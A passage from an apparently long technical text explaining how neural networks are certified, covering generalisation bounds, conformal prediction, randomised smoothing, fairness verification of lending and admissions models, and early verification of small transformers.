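For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training images, the square root is about 15, so the bound on the error rate is about 1,500%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100%.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the bit count with a measure of how far training moved a probability distribution over networks from one chosen in advance. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound of about 58% on the error rate of heavily compressed networks on CIFAR-10, the small photographs from the previous section. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so this bound is not vacuous. But a test set of 10,000 photographs would give an upper bound only about one percentage point above the observed error rate. PAC-Bayes bounds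 are more useful for explaining why trained networks work on new data than for certifying a particular network.

### Conformal prediction

A test bound gives a single error rate for all inputs. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, instead returns a set of possible answers for each input, and the set is usually larger when the network is less sure. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%, and supplies n labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set. The most common version works like this:

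1. For each calibration example, compute a score that is high when the network does badly. A typical choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.85, the set contains every label that the network gives a probability of at least 15%. For a photograph that the network rates 60% dog, 30% wolf and 10% fox, the method returns "dog or wolf".

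The coverage theorem states that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. In the proof, the new example's score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and the set contains the correct label whenever the score takes one of the first 90.

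The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem also holds for bad networks, which produce larger sets. A method that returned every possible label would have perfect coverage but would be useless, like the lender that refuses everyone.

The 90% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Once the calibration set is fixed, the true coverage is usually a little above or below 90%. The typical deviation is three percentage points with 99 calibration examples and one point with 999.

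Coverage can average 90% overall but be much lower for some people. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients are adults and 5% are children. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 93% of the adults and 33% of the children, overall coverage is 90% and the theorem holds. This can easily happen, because adults supply most of the calibration scores and so largely determine q. Coverage can also be much lower for some kinds of input, such as blurred scans when most scans are sharp.

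The hospital can fix this problem by computing a separate q for children, which guarantees 90% coverage among children. It needs at least nine children in the calibration set, or 99 for a guarantee of 99%. Someone also has to decide beforehand which groups matter, and the guarantee still doesn't apply to any individual child.

Exchangeability often fails in practice. *Science of Safe AI* warns that in medicine, each new patient might be unlike the training data. Several newer versions of the method allow for some kinds of shift but require other assumptions.

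Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give calibration examples different weights. If a second hospital has twice the share of patients over 70, those patients' scores count double. This restores 90% coverage at the second hospital if the weights are right and the same scan implies the same probabilities of each diagnosis at both hospitals. In practice, people have to estimate the weights.

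*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei et al., 2025) assumes that the shift raises scores by at most ε, except in a fraction ρ of cases, where scores may change by any amount. To keep 90% coverage when ρ is 2%, the method takes the 92nd percentile of the scores instead of the 90th and adds ε. The user has to supply ε and ρ.

A third approach learns from its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate that the method aims for after every case:

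αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, so a miss makes the next sets larger. Over T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most about 1/(γT), whatever order the cases come in. With γ = 0.005 and 10,000 cases, the difference is at most about two percentage points. The method requires the correct label soon after each case. Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, the sets can still miss many times in a row when conditions change.

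Verification tools also use conformal prediction. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, the star-based verifier, uses it in a sampling method for large networks. A tool that draws its own sample from a region can ensure that the draws are exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies to a random point in the region, whereas an ordinary proof covers every point.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to prove something about every input within a certain distance of a given one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard version of the guarantee, which is tighter than those from earlier work.

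Any classifier f can be run repeatedly on noisy copies of a photograph x whose colour values are scaled from 0 to 1. Each copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for such a copy.

Suppose f answers "dog" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The theorem states that g also answers "dog" for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

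R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula comes from finding the f that is easiest to fool. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and an attacker who changes x by δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ. We know only that the "not dog" region of f contains a share 1 − p of the original cloud. In the worst case, this region lies where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. The ratio of the two densities rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for a share 1 − p of the original cloud to lie beyond it.

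Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ towards this boundary lowers the share of "dog" answers to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This probability stays above one half until the centre of the noise reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other f with the same p, it stays above one half at least that far. Because f could have a flat boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. After a change of 0.5, f would still classify at least 91% of the noisy copies as "dog".

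Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same radius covers a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many. Cohen and colleagues give the example that, on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 25 to each of 100 pixels, or 8 to each of 1,000 pixels. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 1.16 allows each to change by about 0.76 of a step on that scale, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Changing every value by a full step requires a radius of 1.52.

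### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence, using the same binomial reasoning as for test sets. If the bound is no more than one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it uses the bound in place of p in the formula. If f classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as "dog" at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.15, compared with 1.16 if p were known to be exactly 0.99.

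The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random noise produces a radius that is too large. If the radius is correct, the guarantee holds for every change within it, including one chosen by an attacker. The certifier draws the noise, so the guarantee doesn't depend on where the photograph came from. Distribution shift therefore doesn't invalidate a particular photograph's certificate, though it can change how many photographs get one.

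The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 1.6.

The theorem holds for any f, but it is useful only if f can classify very noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues tested ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 on ImageNet photographs in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). It certified 45.4% of the photographs at radius 0.5 when the network had been trained on noisy images, and 0.2% when it had not.

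The certificate applies to g, so the deployed system has to include the vote. Voting takes less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain often by altering a photograph within the certified radius until the vote is nearly tied.

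### Certified accuracy and cost

Most of the later progress comes from making f better at handling noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) put an existing diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an existing classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned-up images still differ from the ones the classifier trained on, and trained the classifier further on the hardest cases. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to remove the noise and classify the image in a single step.

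These are the shares of ImageNet photographs that each method classified correctly and certified:

| Source | Photographs tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The last row has the best results, but they come from only 100 photographs. The binomial interval for 64 successes out of 100 is about 54% to 73%, which overlaps with the interval for the 51.2% in the row above, since that one reaches 56%. At radius 1.5, which is enough to change every colour value by almost a full step, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56%, and Lei and colleagues certified 40%.

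Certification is slow because it runs the network many times. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph in 2019. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues needed 101 seconds for the results in the table, while one earlier diffusion method took 52 minutes. A smaller version of Lei and colleagues' network, with 10,000 noisy copies, took six seconds and certified 45.2% at radius 1.0. Small devices are much slower. Lin and colleagues measured 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 photograph on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a compact network.

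Some methods that report better or faster results change what the certificate means. Lin and colleagues cut the time to certify an ImageNet photograph from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds by running the network once and approximating how it would respond to noise. They sample from the approximation, so their confidence level covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. That error may be large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 83.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, while ordinary smoothing, which runs the network on noisy images, certifies 4.8%.

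In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) add more noise to some pixels than to others. This stretches the certified region, so the radius that holds in every direction depends on the pixel with the least noise. They also report a larger figure based on the region's volume, which they say is not a formal guarantee. In one version, a network chooses the noise for each photograph. The theorem then assumes that an altered photograph gets the same noise settings as the original, but a deployed system that receives only the altered photograph cannot know those settings.

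A deterministic method also exists for Euclidean distance. If a network's design ensures that its outputs never change by more than the input does, the gap between the top two class scores gives a certified radius directly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that such a certificate requires only one run of the network. But the restriction on the design reduces accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1.0, with an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many, but it requires many more runs and has a small chance of error on each photograph.

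### Rare and deliberately chosen inputs

Suppose someone has tampered with a large image classifier so that a small pattern in the corner of a photograph always makes it answer "speed limit". Ordinary photographs don't contain the pattern, so a random test set would almost certainly miss it. The bound computed from that test set would look excellent, and conformal prediction would still give 90% coverage on average. A verifier that covered all images with any pattern in that corner would either prove the problem absent or find a counterexample, but verifiers may not be able to do this for a large network.

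Smoothing works at that size. Its certificate for an ordinary photograph covers the pattern if adding the pattern changes the photograph by less than the radius. Switching just two colour values from 0 to 255 is a change of 1.41, which is outside a radius of 1.16.

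## Certifying that a network treats people fairly

Researchers have used both proofs over regions and bounds from random samples to certify that networks treat people fairly. Fairness has several competing specifications, and a network can satisfy one and badly fail another. "Certified fair" therefore means little unless the reader knows which specification was certified.

### The main measures

Let A be a protected attribute such as sex or race, and let X be everything else the network receives. Ŷ is the network's decision, where 1 means approval, and Y is the true outcome, such as whether the person would repay a loan.

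Most verifiers avoid having to choose the distance d in Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness. They treat two people as alike only if they differ in nothing but the protected attribute, and require the same decision for both:

for all x, a, b: f(x, a) = f(x, b)

This is a flip test: change the recorded sex and see whether the decision changes.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that people get the decision they would have got as members of another group:

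P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b} = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ_{A←b} is the decision the person would have received if their attribute had been b and everything that depends on it had changed accordingly. Working out those further changes requires a causal model.

The remaining measures compare groups. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, is the approval-rate condition from the first section. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome:

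P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration applies to networks that output a probability S. Among people with the same score, the outcome must occur as often as the score indicates, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

Suppose a lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
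|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved who repay | 95% | 82% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are 21 percentage points apart. Approved applicants are also more likely to repay in group A, so the decisions fail the yes-or-no counterpart of calibration. Theorems in a later section show that such conflicts are often unavoidable.

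### A flip is not a causal counterfactual

In a hypothetical town, everyone is either an engineer or a nurse. Of 1,000 men, 700 are engineers, and of 1,000 women, 200 are. A network approves every engineer and refuses every nurse. It receives each person's sex as an input but gives it a weight of zero.

This network passes the flip test for every possible input, and the proof takes one line. But it approves 70% of the men and 20% of the women, because occupation is a proxy for sex.

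Whether the network satisfies counterfactual fairness depends on why men and women have different occupations. Suppose each person has some background trait u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that men become engineers if u is below 0.7 and women if u is below 0.2. The 800 female nurses then have u above 0.2. The 500 of them with u below 0.7 would have been engineers if they were men, and the network would have approved them. Under this causal model, the network is unfair to most of the women it refuses.

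Someone else might argue that sex does not influence occupation in this town, and that the difference arose because the local hospital recruited women from elsewhere. Under that causal model, changing a nurse's sex leaves her a nurse, and the network passes. The network and the data are the same under both causal models, so a verifier given only the weights can't be used to determine which one is right.

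Verifiers usually check whether changing only a person's protected attribute, such as sex or race, changes the network's decision. Wurm calls this "counterfactual fairness", as do Tumlin and colleagues, but neither uses a causal model, so readers need to look at the formula to see which property was verified.

### Two copies of one network

A small lending network shows how a verifier handles the flip test. Let x be income in tens of thousands of dollars, between 0 and 10, and let a be 1 for women and 0 for men. The network approves a loan if y is at least zero, where

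y = ReLU(x + 0.5a − 4) − 1

The verifier writes down the network twice, with the same x and different values of a:

y₀ = ReLU(x − 4) − 1 and y₁ = ReLU(x − 3.5) − 1

It then searches for an x at which one output is negative and the other is not. At x = 4.7, y₀ is −0.3 and y₁ is 0.2, so a woman who earns $47,000 gets the loan and a man with the same income does not.

The verifier can still certify the network for incomes below $30,000 and above $60,000, even though the network as a whole fails. Below $30,000, the hidden unit is off in both copies and both outputs are −1, so the network refuses everyone. Above $60,000, both outputs are at least 1, so it approves everyone.

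This check is harder than checking local robustness because neither input is fixed and the second copy of the network doubles the number of units. Wurm shows how to turn any logical formula into a ReLU network that passes the flip test exactly when the formula has no solution, so this check may also need exponential time in the worst case.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, tried the two-copy method on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, taken from the data science site Kaggle and from earlier papers. The networks predict whether someone earns over $50,000 (the Adult Census dataset), whether someone is a good credit risk (German Credit), or whether a bank's client will open a term deposit (Bank Marketing). On its own, Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, could decide only one of the 25 within 30 hours. Fairify cuts the input space into boxes, removes the neurons that stay at zero throughout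 a box, and runs Z3 on what is left. It decided 19 networks in half an hour each, and three more in an hour with smaller boxes.

All 22 answers were counterexamples, so no network in the benchmark received a fairness certificate. Biswas and Rajan call these networks "verified", but they mean that the tool reached an answer.

One counterexample is enough to refute the property, so a network that violates it in a few regions of the input space gets the same overall verdict as one that violates it in most. Fairify divided the input space for German Credit into 201 boxes. For a network with 24 neurons, it proved the property in 199 boxes and found counterexamples in the other two. For a network with 23 neurons, it proved the property in six and found counterexamples in the other 195.

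Some counterexamples also describe unlikely people. For one Adult Census network, Biswas and Rajan report a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to the paper, differ only in race. Such pairs can arise because the specification covers every combination of values within the permitted ranges, whether or not anyone has it.

When Z3 still ran out of time, Fairify also removed units whose output was almost always zero. Removing them can change the network's decisions, so the certificate applies to the reduced network, which the developer would have to deploy in place of the original.

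Fairify can also check stricter versions of the property. One query counts people of different races as alike even if their marital status differs. A query like this can expose a proxy, but only if someone names the proxy. In the town of engineers and nurses, the network would fail if the specification counted people as alike even when their occupations differed. But that specification forbids any use of occupation, even where occupation affects whether people repay.

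### Training and repairing networks to pass

Since ordinary training produced networks that failed, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a network that passes and try to keep it that way. They used networks with hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units on six datasets, including the three from Fairify. The initial weights were random and close to zero. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. These networks were not yet very useful, and the one for Adult Census was about 75% accurate, roughly the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

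During training, the program randomly replaces some people's protected attribute with another value. In a dataset with two sexes, replacing the sex of half the people would make the recorded sex random, and the network could learn nothing from it. Zhang and Sun choose the replacement rate so that the effects of the different values on each weight cancel out on average.

They then flipped the protected attribute of every person in the test sets. No decision changed for any of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, the share of people whose decision stayed the same ranged from 96.8% (age, Adult Census) down to 25.6% (sex, in a dataset on who passes the bar exam). Their method lowered accuracy slightly on Adult Census, from 83.30% to about 83.23%, and more on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, from 72.53% to 67.75%.

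Zhang and Sun's theorem about the training steps concerns the average update. In an actual batch of 64 people, the effects only roughly cancel, and Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation without ruling one out. This is weaker than a proof that the trained networks are fair, but they consider the networks proved fair and see no need to verify them again. They don't report running Fairify on them. Their tests do support a statistical claim. By the rule of three from the previous section, 6,512 Adult Census test cases without a failure mean, at 95% confidence, that a flip changes the decision for at most about 0.05% of similar people. For German Credit, the bound is 1.5% because there are only 200 test cases.

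Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, fix networks that have already failed. They took biased networks for Adult Census, German Credit, Bank Marketing and Compas from Fairify and a later verifier, FairQuant. The accuracies of two of them match Fairify networks with 45 and 64 neurons. Their method, ProF, works on 100 people from the training data:

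1. For each person, compute interval bounds on the last hidden layer that cover every version of that person with a different protected attribute.
2. Adjust the earlier layers to make these intervals narrower.
3. Use mixed-integer programming to find the smallest change to the final layer that gives all versions of each person the same decision.

Before the repair, the decision depended on the protected attribute for an average of 9.22% of the 100 people. The repair provably reduced this to zero. Across the full datasets, the measured share fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, and a repair took 18 seconds. The certificate covers only the 100 people and their variants, so other applicants have only the measured rate to rely on.

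### Certificates for individual people

If sex has two recorded values, anyone can do the flip test for a particular person by running the network twice. A verifier becomes useful when the specification covers too many cases to try, such as every small change in income and working hours.

NNV3, the star-based tool described earlier, includes a fairness verifier called FairNNV. Tumlin and colleagues ran it on two Adult Census networks, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and one with a single hidden layer of 50. They first varied only the protected attribute, and then let the other attributes vary as well, by up to a fixed amount on the scale that the network uses. The table gives the share of people for whom the tool proved that the decision stays the same:

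| Change allowed in other attributes | 16 + 8 units | 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 87% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

The proofs took under a second per person in the first row. In the last row they took 5.5 seconds for the smaller network and 99 seconds for the larger one.

The low percentages in the last row combine any effect of the protected attribute with the ordinary sensitivity of a classifier. Some people are close to the dividing line, and a small change in their working hours can move them across it even if their sex or race stays the same. The last row is therefore not evidence that the networks discriminate against most people. The first row isolates the protected attribute, and there the networks lack a certificate for 11% to 13% of people.

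### Proofs about a modelled population

Group fairness measures depend on how many people of each kind there are, which can't be determined from a network's weights. FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore takes both the program that makes the decisions and a probability model of the population. It proves or refutes that the program meets a group fairness condition for the modeled population.

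*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) applies the same idea with star sets. For each group, the method computes the exact set of inputs the network approves, as a collection of flat-sided regions. It then calculates the probability that a member of the group falls inside those regions.

The small lending network approves men who earn at least $50,000 and women who earn at least $45,000. Suppose that incomes in the population model are normally distributed, with a mean of $55,000 for men and $50,000 for women and a standard deviation of $10,000 for each group. The network then approves 69% of each group, so its selection rates are provably equal, although it fails the flip test. A network with a threshold of $50,000 for everyone would pass the flip test but approve 69% of men and 50% of women.

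The proof's conclusion depends on the accuracy of the population model. If women actually earn $48,000 on average, the network approves 62% of them, and the gap is seven percentage points.

### Tests that may return no model

The other way to certify a group measure is to use data in place of a population model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose training algorithms that satisfy

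Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the model that the algorithm returns, and g is the amount of unfairness minus the amount the user permits. The probability is over the random draw of the data. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Theirs work in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate model that predicts well and will probably pass the test.
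3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Suppose a university wants a model that predicts which applicants will do well, and requires that the share of good students it misses differ by at most ten percentage points between men and women. The candidate model misses 20% of the good male students and 24% of the good female ones. If the second part of the data contains 1,000 good students of each sex, the 95% upper bound on the gap is about 7.6 points, so the algorithm returns the model. With only 100 of each, the same observed gap gives a bound of about 15.5 points, so the algorithm returns nothing.

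*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) does not let its method try another candidate after a failure, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, as it was for the team that tested 20 versions of a network.

Thomas and colleagues tried their method on data from 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting university grades from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard algorithms, one of them a neural network, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the project's web page, UMass' *AI Safety*. Two Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within 0.05 points. Their 95% confidence level is only approximate, because these versions rely on approximations such as the central limit theorem.

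The standard models also show the weakness of the flip test. As described, they take only exam scores as input, so changing a student's sex cannot change the prediction. They would pass the test for every student while systematically underrating women.

In a second experiment, the task was to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms stayed within the fairness limits under all five. Two other fairness-aware methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each exceeded the limit under at least one definition.

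The guarantee limits the fraction of all runs that return an unfair model, and runs that return no model count toward the total. With δ = 5%, an algorithm that returned a model in only one run out of ten could satisfy the guarantee even if half of those models were unfair. A user who receives a model therefore can't necessarily be 95% confident that it is fair.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) acknowledges that an algorithm that always answers "no solution found" trivially satisfies the guarantee. An earlier version of the proposal, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), suggests that users who get no model return to their existing procedure. This is a sensible default, but the existing procedure has not passed the test either.

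### When the population changes

A model that was fair on last year's applicants may not be fair on this year's. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses a change in how often each outcome occurs within a group. Suppose half the applicants in both groups would repay, and a lender approves 90% of those who would and 20% of those who would not, so it approves 55% of each group. If the share who would repay in one group then falls to 40%, the lender approves 48% of that group. Selection rates are no longer equal, though the lender has changed nothing. Error rates are still equal because the lender approves the same 90% and 20% in both groups.

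This holds only if the data the network receives about people who would repay follow the same distribution as before, and likewise for people who would not. A recession could easily violate that condition by pushing some careful borrowers into default. The network would still approve them because they look careful on paper, so its error rates would change too.

Another kind of shift changes the mix of people. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and women in the north of a country, and 50% of men and 40% of women in the south. The overall gap is one percentage point if 10% of each sex live in the south, and five points if half do. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm by Stephen Giguere and colleagues for such cases. The user states the future proportions, or a range for them, and the algorithm returns a model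 only if it can bound the unfairness for that future population. Often it can't, and in experiments for *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty found no solution in up to five of ten runs at a given setting.

More general certificates allow any kind of shift up to a given size. Suppose at most 5% of each group's applicants differ from those in the original population. Each group's approval rate can then change by at most five percentage points, so a gap of three points can grow to at most 13. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives bounds for group fairness measures in general. Its example is an income classifier trained on 2014 data from US states, which can be both less accurate and less fair on 2018 data. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) measures the shift by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how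 far people's data would have to move to turn one population into the other.

Each of these certificates requires someone to set a limit on the shift before it happens. A generous limit produces a bound too loose to be useful, as the jump from three points to 13 shows, and the actual shift may exceed a strict limit.

### What the formulas leave out

The best-known criticism of this approach is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues. They argue that fairness belongs to a social system of people, institutions and technology, and that researchers who analyse only a model's inputs and outputs have drawn the boundary of that system in the wrong place. They also argue that no formula can fully capture fairness, because it is partly procedural, it depends on context, and people must be able to dispute what it means.

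A fairness certificate does not establish that the labels are accurate. Records of reoffending usually show whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and the police arrest 300 of them in the first group and 200 in the second. A network that predicts arrests perfectly has no errors in either group when judged against these records, so a certificate of equal error rates would be valid. The network would still rate 50% more people as dangerous in the first group, although the same number reoffended in each. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) offers a partial check by looking for small changes to the training labels that would have altered the decision about a particular person. This shows where a decision depends on doubtful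 labels, but not which labels are wrong.

A fairness certificate for a risk score doesn't cover the sentence a judge imposes, because the judge may follow the score for some defendants and override it for others. Nor does a certificate give a refused applicant an explanation, an appeal or compensation. *Towards algorithm auditing* reports the legal objection that judging fairness cannot be automated under current law because courts in the European Union do it case by case.

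Some of the people who build these guarantees accept much of this. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes its network layer, which enforces group fairness constraints, as "one tool within a comprehensive fairness strategy". It acknowledges that definitions of fairness may conflict and that choosing the protected attributes and tolerances takes expertise in the field concerned. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* extends the guarantees a little by constraining the later effects of decisions on people as well as the decisions themselves.

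The reply to the critics is that an explicit measure gives people something definite to dispute. In Thomas and colleagues' system, the user types in the requirement, for example

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

where FN is the false negative rate. An applicant's lawyer can object that 0.1 is too generous, that the false negative rate is the wrong statistic, or that the labels behind it are biased. Anyone with suitable data can also check whether the model meets the requirement. Neither is possible when a company says only that it takes fairness seriously.

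Counterexamples help in a similar way. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer from an earlier interview study who wanted a tool to produce "a hundred examples" of a fairness problem, so that colleagues would more easily accept that the problem existed. Fairify can supply such examples, but only of the kind of unfairness that its formula describes, so it would find none in the network that approves engineers and refuses nurses.

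## What has been certified about language models

The lending networks in the previous section turn a few numbers into a decision, while a language model extends a text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

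Researchers have proved properties of very small language models from their weights. For large models, they have bounded the probability of a bad response, either to one prompt or to prompts drawn from a distribution they chose.

### Why language models are hard to verify

Nearly all language models are transformers, and attention is the operation that sets them apart. For each token, the network computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, and the scores determine how much information passes between tokens. An ordinary layer in a ReLU network multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights, but in attention both factors vary, so their product is a curved surface that flat bounds fit badly.

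Suppose one number q in a query and one number k in a key both lie between −1 and 1. Their product has two linear upper bounds:

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second bound is exact there, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues always used the first bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two and adjusts the mixture for each product, much as α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes. An even mixture gives qk ≤ 1. For a 20-token sentence with 512 numbers per token, one layer computes 204,800 such products just to get the scores, and the errors in the bounds accumulate.

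Transformers also normalise each token's numbers, usually by dividing them by a measure of their spread. This is another operation in which both parts vary, here the numbers and the divisor. Liu and colleagues' standard test models leave out this division.

Text also makes it harder to describe the inputs and outputs. A word can't change by a small numerical amount, as a pixel's brightness can. A response of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10¹⁶⁰ forms.

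Even with unlimited computing time, a verifier would need a formula for "harmful" or "true". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation substitutes some test that a program can run. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and concluded that fact-checking has no formal specification to verify against. Fact-checking organisations also use different rating scales. One has six grades, another has five, the last of which is "uncheckable", and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

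### A box around a sentence

The competition benchmark safeNLP avoids most of these difficulties by verifying only the last step. An encoder turns a sentence into 30 numbers, called its embedding, and a small classifier assigns the embedding to a class. The verifier receives only the classifier and a box, meaning a range for each of the 30 numbers, so it doesn't need to support the encoder's architecture. Kaulen and colleagues record that the verifier NNV entered this benchmark, although Tumlin and colleagues list no transformers among the architectures that its newest version supports.

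A successful proof shows that the classifier gives the same class to every point in a given box. A user would want to know that the system recognises a request however someone words it. The proof can support that conclusion only if all rewordings fall inside the box, and the verifier is not given any information about whether they do.

Many paraphrases may fall outside the box. If each of the 30 numbers representing a paraphrase independently has a 95% chance of falling within its range, all 30 do so only 21% of the time. A larger box contains more paraphrases, but it may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the same class would be wrong.

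Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. A counterexample may therefore be a list of 30 numbers that the encoder never produces, so a classifier can fail verification without misclassifying any actual text.

### Small transformers

Liu and colleagues verified complete transformers, from word embeddings to final class. They used ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative with 81% to 92% accuracy. Eight had between one and six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers. For each of 1,400 tasks, they searched for the largest distance ε for which they could prove that changing one word's embedding by up to ε leaves the class the same. On six-layer models, their better method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as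 Shi and colleagues' method.

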